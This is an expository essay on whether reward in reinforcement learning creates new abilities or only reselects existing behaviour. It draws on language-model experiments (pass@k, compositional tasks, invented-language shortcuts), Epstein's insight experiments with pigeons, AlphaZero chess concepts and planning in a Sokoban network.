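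The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the word with which the trained model usually begins. When Zhang and colleagues had the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself, its success rate rose to 13.23%. That single word accounted for 35% of the gain. Starting with "Alright, I" worked less well. The tokens borrowed later in the answer added another 5.2 points.

Many of these later tokens look trivial. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and often they only altered the phrasing. In one of the few more interesting cases, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809 and would have moved on next. The trained model supplied the token "Wait" instead, and the base model then generated the rest of the sentence, which was about needing to check for double counting.

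When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to use "Wait" in places where the trained model tended to use it, the success rate fell to 4.48%. Under another rule for inserting the word, all 282 answers with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly six times per answer.

These results give considerable support to the view that reward only selects among existing behaviour. The base model wrote 96% of each answer, including the check for double counting, and could also have produced any of the borrowed tokens itself. A single ordinary word at the start made it right about a third more often, without any change to its parameters.

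But the small number of borrowed tokens is slightly misleading, because the trained model had to compute its preferred token at every position. A beginner might win many chess games if a grandmaster chose one in every twenty-five of their moves, but this wouldn't show that the beginner already knew how to play well. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the two models will differ most, but not to which token to use there. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token at the points of difference, the success rate was only 14.74%.

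Of the three grades of novelty, this looks most like a new frequency for old behaviour. The base model could pause and check its work, but it seldom did so at the right moment. But knowing when to check is a large part of being good at mathematics, and none of the fixed rules could replace it. A supporter of the third view would say the rewards produced a new rule for choosing among old behaviours, much as they did for the learner with the lever.

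Zhang and colleagues also ran the test with many attempts. The table shows the percentage of the 120 problems solved, based on a separate, larger set of answers.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combination of the two solves about 6 points more than either model alone, although the confidence interval for the gain over the base model just includes zero. The gain over the trained model means that its choices can be useful on problems it tends to miss, perhaps because the base model's answers are more varied. Zhang and colleagues say that none of this establishes that reward created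 lines of reasoning the base model could not have produced.

### What pass@k misses

A model that makes many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Luck probably helps the base model more than the trained one, because its answers vary more. In sets of 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 9.4 different final answers from the base model and 8.0 from the trained model. Some of the base model's recovery with many attempts may therefore come from lucky guesses, but Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems by hand, which is too few to estimate how much.

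The conclusion also depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. In the last table, the trained model is more than 8 points ahead at 64 attempts, so someone who stopped there might have concluded that training had extended the range of problems it could solve. The results at 256 attempts don't support that conclusion.

Sampling settings can also hide things that the base model is able to do. Yue and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and then kept only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95% of the probability. Suppose a model gives one token a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. At this temperature the second token falls to 2.5%, and the cut-off then removes it. If a solution depends on that token, the model will fail however many attempts it gets, even though it would have produced the token one time in ten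 without these settings.

No finite number of failed attempts can show that an answer is impossible rather than very rare. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Their models may therefore have had a small chance from the start of solving some of the 226 problems they learned to solve.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (October 2026), Rath, Dandekar and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. For any one problem, pass@k depends only on how often the model is right. If a model solves a geometry problem 10% of the time by drawing an extra line before training, and 10% of the time by using coordinates afterward, its pass@k is the same for every k, even though it may have learned a new method.

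To see whether this matters in practice, Rath and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, either with GRPO or on the shortest of its own correct answers. GRPO made the model's answers less varied and the other method made them more varied, in all three runs of each. Yet with 32 attempts, the two methods scored almost the same, at about 97%. On harder problems, which left plenty of room to improve, the scores also became too close to tell apart after the first few attempts.

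The harder problems also show why the comparison has to include the starting model. GRPO beat the other method there on a single attempt, but neither did better than the model they both started from, so GRPO had only done less damage. Rath and colleagues tested a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the size of these effects could be quite different in larger models. But the point about what pass@k depends on is simple algebra, so it holds for models of any size.

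A model can prove something that nobody had proved before without reward having created the ability to do so. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Even if every proof is correct and new, the base model might have been able to find them too. AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices without any change to its language models' weights, so a system can make a discovery without reward having altered the model. To find out what reward contributed to OpenAI's results, we would need to know how the company trained the model, including what worked solutions it saw. Someone would also have to give the base model the same problems, with the same tools and a comparable number of attempts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model or what the base model can prove, so the proofs are compatible with all three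 views.

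## Can reward join known skills into new procedures?

To know what a learner could do before training, researchers can teach it separate skills, check that it has each one, and then set it a task that needs several of them. A well-known experiment of this kind used pigeons.

### Pigeons with a box and a banana

In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that chimpanzees sometimes solved a problem suddenly and smoothly after a quiet spell, rather than by trial and error. In one test, a banana hung out of reach, and the chimpanzee had to get it indirectly, such as by moving a box and climbing onto it. In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues gave pigeons the same problem, with a toy banana and a small box.

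The successful birds had learned three things. They earned food for pushing the box towards a green spot at floor level, with no banana in the chamber. They also earned food for climbing onto a box fixed beneath the banana and pecking the banana, with no green spot. When the banana hung out of reach, jumping or flying at it earned them nothing.

In the test, the box stood some way from the banana, and the green spot was gone. Each bird stretched towards the banana, turned to the box, and turned back. After about a minute, it suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, looking up at the banana as it pushed. It stopped the box under the banana, climbed on and pecked the banana.

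*Pigeons Canaries and Problem Solving* (1984), Epstein's reply to a critic, reports that the experiment used 11 pigeons and that all three with full training solved the problem the first time they faced it. The other birds had incomplete training, and those that had never learned to push did not push during the test, so they could not solve the problem.

Three birds is a small number, but Epstein later got similar results with longer sequences. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (1985), a pigeon learned to climb, push and peck separately. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), another bird had also learned to open a door. When Epstein put the box behind the door, the bird fetched it and reached the banana in under four minutes.

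Food arrived only after a bird had completed the whole sequence, so reward cannot have selected the sequence before it first occurred. Epstein (1985), in *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It*, tries to explain, moment by moment, how the sequence arose. The scene resembled two training scenes at once, so the bird wavered between them. Stretching towards the banana faded first, because the bird had learned that going after an out-of-reach banana was useless. That left the bird facing the box, which was its cue to push. Epstein thinks it pushed towards the banana because pecking the banana had earned food. Each push brought the box closer to the spot beneath the banana, where it became the bird's cue to climb. Some birds climbed too early, got down and pushed a bit further.

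Epstein calls the last of these processes automatic chaining. One behaviour changes what the animal sees, and the new sight sets off another behaviour. He gives an equation for it:

y → y + λ(1 − y)y′

Here, for example, y is the probability of climbing, y′ is the probability of pushing, and λ measures how strongly pushing raises the probability of climbing. The equation applies while y′ is rising. His equation for reward is y → y + α(1 − y), which is Minsky's rule for the animal at the junction, with α in place of 1 − q.

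Epstein used these equations and two others to model people who had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to hold at once. Nobody rewarded them along the way, so α was zero. The model still reached the solution, because tying an object to one string made swinging it more likely, and swinging it made joining the strings more likely. But the result is less impressive than it sounds, because Epstein had to estimate each λ for this problem, and the λs already describe which behaviour leads to which.

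Epstein says that his pigeons met all the traditional criteria for insight, and that simple processes explain what they did. This could mean either that pigeons have insight or that the criteria are too weak. Cook and Fowler (2014) repeated the experiment, and their pigeons also combined the two skills quickly. When Cook and Fowler then offered the birds two boxes, only one of which a bird could stand on, the birds pushed both, which suggests that they did not understand what the box was for. This supports Epstein's view that simple processes explain the pigeons' behaviour, but it leaves open how Köhler's chimpanzees solved their problems.

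On either interpretation, earlier rewards had prepared the birds to combine the skills but had not selected the combination itself. Without that training, a pigeon would have had little reason to push a box.

### From f and g to f(g(x))

Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with a language model in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to Qu, they first trained the model on individual functions such as f and g, and withheld the combination f(g(x)). With reinforcement learning, the model then learned combinations it had not seen.

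Yuan and colleagues report that the model could also handle longer chains of functions than any used in its reinforcement learning. The skill carried over to a different kind of task, for which the model had learned only the individual steps. Supervised next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

The transfer is the most interesting result because memorising which functions go together would not explain why the model got better at combining the steps of a different task. The supervised comparison also makes it unlikely that the model improved just by seeing the right examples.

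A large pretrained model was trained on many passages in which someone does one thing and then does something else to the result. Reward may therefore have strengthened a general tendency to combine steps that the model already had, and nobody can search the pretraining data thoroughly enough to find out.

### Shortcuts in an invented language

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language and training a model on it from scratch, so they knew exactly what the model had seen.

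The language has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more fixed strings of two to six letters, and no string belongs to two letters, so a string can contract back to only one letter. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions with no particular goal. The model learned to write each step as the old word, the change and the new word.

For the main task, the researchers started with one letter, expanded it several times, and asked the model to reduce the resulting word back to the original letter. The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps in between followed the rules.

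Answers were limited to 256 tokens. At level 1, the shortest solution made of single steps fits within this limit. It is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. The researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on all five.

The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, 16 from each of five levels. It solved 14 problems (17.5%), of which ten were at level 1, three at level 2, and one at level 3. It solved none at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those two levels with only 16 attempts per problem.

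It did this by taking shortcuts. In the paper's example, "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". A model that takes one step at a time would reduce "bae" as follows:

bae → bc → a

The trained model goes straight from "bae" to "a" without writing out the middle step, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro. The model also learned to make two unrelated contractions at once. If "dff" contracts to "b", it can turn "dffae" into "bc" in a single step. Pretraining contained neither kind of shortcut.

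At first, reward mostly made the model better at single contractions, and the shortcuts appeared late. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single contractions at around 12,500. Double contractions came later still. The model discovered new macros fastest at around 10,000 rounds. By the end, most of the macros it used were ones it had used earlier in training.

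Reward could start this process even though the base model never solved the hardest problems, because the model did solve a few at levels 2 and 3. No solution made only of single steps fits within the limit at those levels, so these solutions must have skipped something, whether or not the skip was valid. Rewarding them could make skipping more common, and an answer that skips several steps can solve a level 4 problem. If this is right, rewards at the easier levels shaped the model's behaviour gradually, as rewards for quarter turns shaped the pigeon's.

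### Learning from failures too

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model by rejection fine-tuning, which samples several answers to each problem, throws away the wrong ones, and trains the model to predict the right ones. They used the same problems and reward as for reinforcement learning with GRPO. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving it. The gap was largest on the hardest problems.

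Rejection fine-tuning produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. GRPO produced far fewer invalid shortcuts and many more valid ones, which suggests that its advantage didn't come simply from exploring more.

To explain this, the paper considers a group of G answers to the same problem, of which n are correct. Suppose some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the feature gives a positive number times

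k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

GRPO therefore makes a feature more common if it appears in a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, and less common if it appears in a smaller share.

In this experiment, G was 4, so suppose two answers are correct and two are wrong. An invalid shortcut appears in one of the correct answers and both wrong ones, so its score is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, and GRPO makes it rarer. A valid shortcut appears in one correct answer and neither wrong one, so its score is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, and GRPO makes it more common. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the correct answers, where each shortcut appears once, so it reinforces both.

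When Epstein's trainer gave a bird food for turning its head, the food also strengthened a wing lift that happened to accompany the turn. Rejection fine-tuning has the same problem. Comparing the rewarded turns with the unrewarded ones would show that the wing lift did not affect whether the bird got food.

The formula leaves out GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change and the penalty for moving away from the base model. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ in practice because training repeatedly uses small groups of answers, so the model can learn to repeat an invalid step that happens to appear in a few successful answers.

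Both methods are forms of selection, since they act only on answers the model has produced. But they led to quite different skills from the same starting point, so how the selection works matters a great deal.

### What the base model has to supply

The pretrained model needed a bias towards contractions as well as the individual rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. For a word that allowed three expansions and one contraction, equal weighting would make the contraction the next step 25% of the time, and their usual setting raised this to 57%. Models whose pretraining strongly favoured contractions developed shortcuts earlier and used more of them, while models with little or no such bias never developed them reliably.

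Favouring contractions means the model sees more of them overall and more of them in a row. To separate these effects, the researchers made another dataset with as many contractions as one of the successful versions, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it developed hardly any more shortcuts than one whose pretraining hadn't favoured contractions. So the increase in shortcuts came from practice at following one contraction with another.

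Epstein's birds had a similar advantage, because pushing the box ended in a scene that already cued them to climb. In both cases, the learner's experience linked the result of one skill to the start of the next. A selectionist can fairly say that the model had already practised the procedure in pretraining and reward only shortened it, although the pretraining data never went from "bae" to "a" in one step.

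A shortcut in this language is also a fixed string of letters, so the model might have memorised a list of them. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, logical circuits to simplify. One operation was XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. B XOR B is therefore always 0, and A XOR 0 is always A. A model working one step at a time would use both facts in turn, whereas a model using a macro would go straight from A XOR (B XOR B) to A.

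Supervised training taught the model the single steps but none of the macros that the researchers later analysed. The researchers replaced names such as XOR with meaningless symbols so that the model could not rely on what it had read about them. They then trained it using GRPO, with a reward for the final answer. At four levels where single steps would not fit within the limit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems out of 40, with 16 attempts at each problem. Before GRPO, it had rarely solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid macro.

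The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised the macros as strings. The two kinds of macro required in training worked in all 42 test circuits where they applied. A third kind, never required in training, replaces X OR (Y XOR Y) with X. The model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

This is good evidence that the model had learned an operation, but weaker evidence about where the operation came from. Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a great deal of text, probably including plenty of algebra. Hiding the word "XOR" doesn't rule out that the model already had the general idea of simplifying an expression in one go. Abdulsalam and colleagues make a similar objection to the study by Yuan and colleagues, and it applies to some extent here.

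### When better parts are enough

A model might also gain a new procedure by getting better at each step, without learning anything about how to combine the steps, because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a model gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right about 0.6% of the time. Raising its success rate on each step to 95% raises its success rate on all ten to about 60%.

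*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that this explains much of the apparent novelty. To test it, the researchers invented four systems of algebra. In one, the model adds three-letter codes letter by letter, with A as 0 and B as 1, so ABC plus BBB is BCD. Every problem during reinforcement learning had only one operation, while the test problems had two to five.

Before training, the models had failed some test problems 128 times in a row. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. A model's accuracy on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on whole problems fairly well, as the argument implies. The models had been rewarded only for solutions with a single operation, so, as with the pigeons, training the parts was enough.

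Failing 128 times is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The paper gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model would solve the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so it would probably fail all 128 attempts, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Some of the newly solved problems may have been ones the model could already solve occasionally.

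The other reason is that these problems mostly repeat one kind of operation. A model that can add two codes only has to repeat that step to add five. *OMEGA* (2025) used a harder test, training models with reinforcement learning on two different mathematical skills and then giving them problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed to combine them. Training on individual skills may likewise not be enough according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). It found that training worked better in the other direction, since practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

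Making individual steps more reliable therefore helps a model that can already combine them, but it doesn't train the model to choose the right steps or put them in order. Rewarding individual steps can also make a model worse at some of them, because training maximises the average reward over all the problems. In the algebra experiment, the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

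### When the parts stay separate

Qu tested directly whether knowing the parts is enough for reward to teach the combination. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G.

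Qu gave three small language models different kinds of supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a fully correct answer. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on 150 new problems, before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
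| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

In Qu's terms, the task is acquisition-limited for the models that learned F only and composition-limited for those that learned F and G separately. With 300 combinations, the first two models already solve most of the problems, and reward mainly strengthens their existing behaviour.

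The second row is the most informative. All three models knew both operations, but none had solved any of the 150 problems in 64 attempts at each. Two learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while Gemma went from 0% to 48%. Qu checked Gemma's attempts on the separate training problems from before reinforcement learning and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for Gemma to start learning.

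Minsky would have predicted this for the two Qwen models, which apparently never produced a correct combination to reward. The experiment also shows that reward needs little variation to work. A hundred worked examples got both models started, and reward then raised their success rates about sevenfold.

Another of Qu's results suggests that testing skills separately can miss some that a model has. Some models were trained on G in 300 combinations but never by itself. They almost always failed when asked to do G alone, but they used it correctly in some longer answers, and reward made those answers much more common.

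Qu's result may help explain a disagreement between two other studies. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small problems in a finite number system, where each answer feeds into the next problem. When the model's supervised training included chains of two, reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five. Without those chains in training, reinforcement learning made no difference, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. *Select and Improve* describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

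But the model in *Select and Improve* had to start its reinforcement learning with chains of at least three, while Yuan and colleagues' model could learn from pairs. A model that occasionally joins two steps by luck may almost never join three. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with rewards for chains of two and count how many of these the model solves before training.

### Is a new arrangement a creation?

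One can argue that reward still only selects among existing behaviour, because the learners already had the parts and something other than reward first joined them. The shortcut from "bae" to "a" follows from two rules that the model knew, and the pigeons had earned food for every act they used. The layout of the chamber led the pigeons to combine these acts, while Gemma first combined the parts in a few lucky attempts. When nothing joined the parts for the two Qwen models, reward achieved nothing.

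One can argue that combining known skills creates new behaviour, since most new things are combinations of existing parts. A new recipe uses familiar ingredients, and a new proof may use only familiar steps. Epstein suggests in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into Behavioral Laboratory* (1986) that psychologists should perhaps judge novelty by looking for new combinations of old behaviours. By that standard, the pigeon did something new, although rewarding the combination did not produce it. The language models in the grammar experiment are a better example of creation by reward. They could not solve the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but they learned to solve them over thousands of rounds of reward, without a teacher showing them any shortcuts.

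The disagreement is partly about a word, but there is also a factual question of whether a learner acquires one particular arrangement or gets better at arranging things. If reward had only made "bae" to "a" more frequent, a selectionist could describe the change completely by giving the old and new frequencies. That description is less complete if rewarding some combinations also enables the learner to produce others.

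The results of the circuit experiment are mixed. The macro that training never required worked in most of the circuits where the model could have used it, so the rewards had taught the model something beyond the cases they covered. But all three macros it learned remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model didn't use a different sort of simplification, which replaces (X AND Y) OR X with X, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

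## Can reward produce new representations and options?

Every macro in the circuit experiment combined rules the model already had. A learner that gained a new representation would go further, because it could detect something about its situation that it could not detect before. Finding better weights for existing features, as Samuel's checkers program did, does not give a learner a new representation.

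### How a reward changes a feature

In a neural network, the features themselves can change. The first layer combines the numbers that describe the situation into features, later layers combine those into further features, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for each action. The weights that determine these combinations are usually random before training.

Take the learner with the lever and the light again, but put one feature between the inputs and the decision. Suppose the value of this feature is

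0.6 × lever + 0.2 × light

and the learner multiplies it by an output weight of 1 to get its total for pressing the lever. If the lever is there and the light is on, the total is 0.8, and the learner presses with a probability of about 0.69. Suppose it does press and gets an advantage of 1, and the step size is also 1.

The update begins at the output. The probability of pressing was 0.31 short of certainty, and the policy gradient uses this shortfall as its correction. The output weight rises by the correction times the feature's value, which is about 0.25. The correction also travels back through the output weight to the inputs. That weight was 1, so the weights for the lever and the light each rise by 0.31, and the feature becomes

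0.91 × lever + 0.51 × light

Before the reward, the feature responded three times as strongly to the lever as to the light. Now it responds less than twice as strongly, so it measures something slightly different. This procedure is called backpropagation. In a larger network, it gives each feature its own correction based on how that feature affected the action, and it doesn't correct features that had no effect.

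Barto's contrast between selection and instruction applies to the action, since the reward only evaluates what the learner tried. It applies less well inside the network, where the learner calculates from the reward for one action which way to move every weight, rather than trying several versions of a feature and keeping the best.

### How much can a pass-or-fail reward teach?

Even so, a pass-or-fail reward may carry too little information to build many useful features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun's comparison of learning to a cake, in which predicting one part of an observation from another is the sponge, learning from labels is the icing, and learning from an occasional reward is the cherry.

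We can measure this information in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when half the attempts succeed. When one attempt in eight succeeds, it is about 0.54 bits, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates, and when 1% succeed, the formula gives only about 0.08. Nearly every attempt then fails, so one more failure is hardly news. At that rate, 100,000 attempts yield about 8,000 bits, as much as 1,000 characters of plain text. A language model can have billions of weights, so the rewards can't specify them one by one.

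According to *STRIDE* (2026), this figure also limits how much guidance a learner can get from the reward. A long proof with a slip in its last line and a page of nonsense both get a 0, which doesn't show what went wrong in either. The guidance can also fall far below the limit. For example, a random reward that is 1 half the time carries a full bit of information, but none of it is about mathematics.

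One reply is that small amounts of information add up. In an experiment in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), a program walked around a grid for 30 steps at a time. It got a reward of 1 if it spent the last three steps at or next to a goal, and 0 otherwise. The program learned a good policy from 30 walks per update, so no update could draw on more than 30 bits of reward. But the task was very small, and the network had only four units in each hidden layer.

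Observations carry much more information than rewards, but a simple policy-gradient learner makes poor use of them. If the advantage is zero, the weights stay the same, whatever the learner observed. Suppose a robot passes a locked cupboard one day and finds a key the next. If it kept only its estimate of the best policy, it may have no record of the cupboard, which didn't matter until it found the key. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) criticises every method that retains information about policies and discards past observations for this.

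Value predictions help close this gap. A learner that predicts its future reward at every step can compare each prediction with the next one, so over a hundred steps it gets a hundred errors to learn from instead of one final score. These errors contain no information beyond what was in the rewards and observations, but they let the learner use what it has observed about which situations lead to which, as when the robot learned to value the kitchen because of the cupboard.

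The information objection limits how much rewards can specify, not how complex the resulting features can be. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, yet they determine, for every position, which moves win. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that no layer of a network can add information about a position that wasn't already in the input. For example, the placement of the pieces already determines whether White can force checkmate in three moves, and a feature that detects this saves the next layer from having to work it out. So a learner could gain a new feature from only a few bits of information from reward, although it may need an enormous number of attempts and a network that makes useful features easy to learn.

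### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network started with random weights and trained for a million steps. McGrath and colleagues examined copies of it from different points in training, looking for concepts that human players use, such as how safe the king is, how freely the pieces can move, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program that has a formula for each of them, and the researchers defined another 116 themselves.

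The search for each concept used a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the numbers a layer of the network produces. Each probe was fitted to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested on others. If a probe works well on a layer but badly on the raw board, the network has presumably done part of the computation.

Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. They began to improve after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards, probes of the later layers accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in the score. Many other concepts first became detectable at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results, so the concepts did not depend on a particular set of starting weights.

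A probe can also succeed because the network computes something that is only correlated with the concept, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Some human concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find at any stage. But the network clearly learned to compute many things about chess that it did not compute at the start.

Reward only partly explains this, because the network also learned from the search. For each move in its practice games, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, and the network learns to match the probabilities the search gives to all the legal moves. These probabilities are much more like a label than a pass-or-fail reward. McGrath and colleagues think learning to match them indirectly pushed the network to predict the consequences of moves, which would help explain why a probe could detect an opponent's threat of checkmate.

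The architecture helped too. The network receives the board as an 8-by-8 grid that shows where each kind of piece stands, and its filters combine neighbouring squares, so it could count pieces with almost no training. The search relies on the network's judgements of positions, which came from the results of games. Without those results, the search would have had no basis for ranking most lines of play. Reward was therefore necessary, but the study can't separate its contribution from that of the search.

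In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They found directions in the network's activations that separated the lines of play its search chose from those it rejected. They then discarded any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero could apply reasonably well, or could not learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further test removed concepts that human games represented as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

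Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. In total, that is about 13 of 52 puzzles correct before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 after. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no control group took both tests without studying the solutions.

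In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still stand better. Schut and colleagues note that human players also provoke pawn moves like this, but that the planned sacrifice is unusual. More generally, they find that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb, which looks more like recombining existing ideas than creating new ones.

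Whether the ideas are new to grandmasters also matters less here than whether they were new to AlphaZero. The comparison with the earlier version is better evidence on that question because it shows that AlphaZero learned to apply the concepts late in training. But as before, the training included search.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

A clearer test would remove the search. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned to play without any search program or built-in model of how the boxes move. After 250 million steps of practice, the network solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

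They suspected that the network marked each square with the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, or with "never". They fitted probes to look for these marks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes of the network's middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Similar probes of the raw board scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Board probes that could also use the neighbouring squares scored only about 0.4.

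Together, the marks usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the marks became more accurate during the wait, and the network then solved more of the difficult puzzles.

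Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used its plan by changing the marks. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to mark the short route "never" and to point towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the network itself took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, and it pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

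*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a box's position, and it uses them to extend a route one square at a time. So the network learned part of a model of the game, although nobody trained it to predict the next board.

This is better evidence than AlphaZero that reward can produce a new part. The network began with random weights, and nobody gave it examples of plans. Over the first 50 million steps, the marks became easier to detect and the network developed the ability to benefit from extra time.

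However, the rewards gave the network more guidance than a single pass or fail would have. It got 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off, and got 10 for finishing the puzzle, with a small penalty for every step. It also learned to predict its future rewards. Rewarding each box is a form of shaping, and without it the network might have needed far more practice.

The architecture also suits the task because the network can store and extend a route in its memory. This memory has the shape of the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network normally updates it three times before each move. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in versions without the extra updates and in a more conventional network. They leave open whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan in any environment. In this case, the designers supplied a memory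 suited to planning, and training with rewards produced the plans and the method of making them.

### Features that don't depend on reward

An animal can also learn about its surroundings before it gets any reward. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on.

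Until then, rats in the third group made many more wrong turns than those that regularly got food. The day after they first found food, their errors dropped sharply, to about the level of the regularly rewarded rats. Tolman called this latent learning. The rats had apparently learned the layout while wandering, and the food gave them a reason to use it. A simple policy-gradient learner would have learned nothing in the first ten days, because every run would have had an advantage of zero.

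The unrewarded rats may have had some reward, since finishing a run also let them leave the maze. They made somewhat fewer errors over time even without food. But the sudden improvement is hard to explain if food had to strengthen each correct turn separately.

Engineers have used a similar idea to speed up reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) describes a program called UNREAL, which adds three tasks to ordinary training. The program learns how to change the picture on the screen as much as possible, predicts the next reward from the last three frames, and gets extra practice at estimating value from stored experience. It adds the errors from these tasks to its main error and uses the total to train a single network.

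*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that UNREAL needed less experience than the program it was based on. UNREAL's added tasks train the features that its policy uses, but they don't choose its actions. The policy may therefore already have useful features when a reward arrives.

UNREAL is weaker evidence for learning without reward than it first appears, because two of its tasks use the game's own rewards and the task of changing the picture uses a reward that the designers invented. It does show that things other than a game's score can shape the features, but the rats are a better example of learning with no obvious reward.

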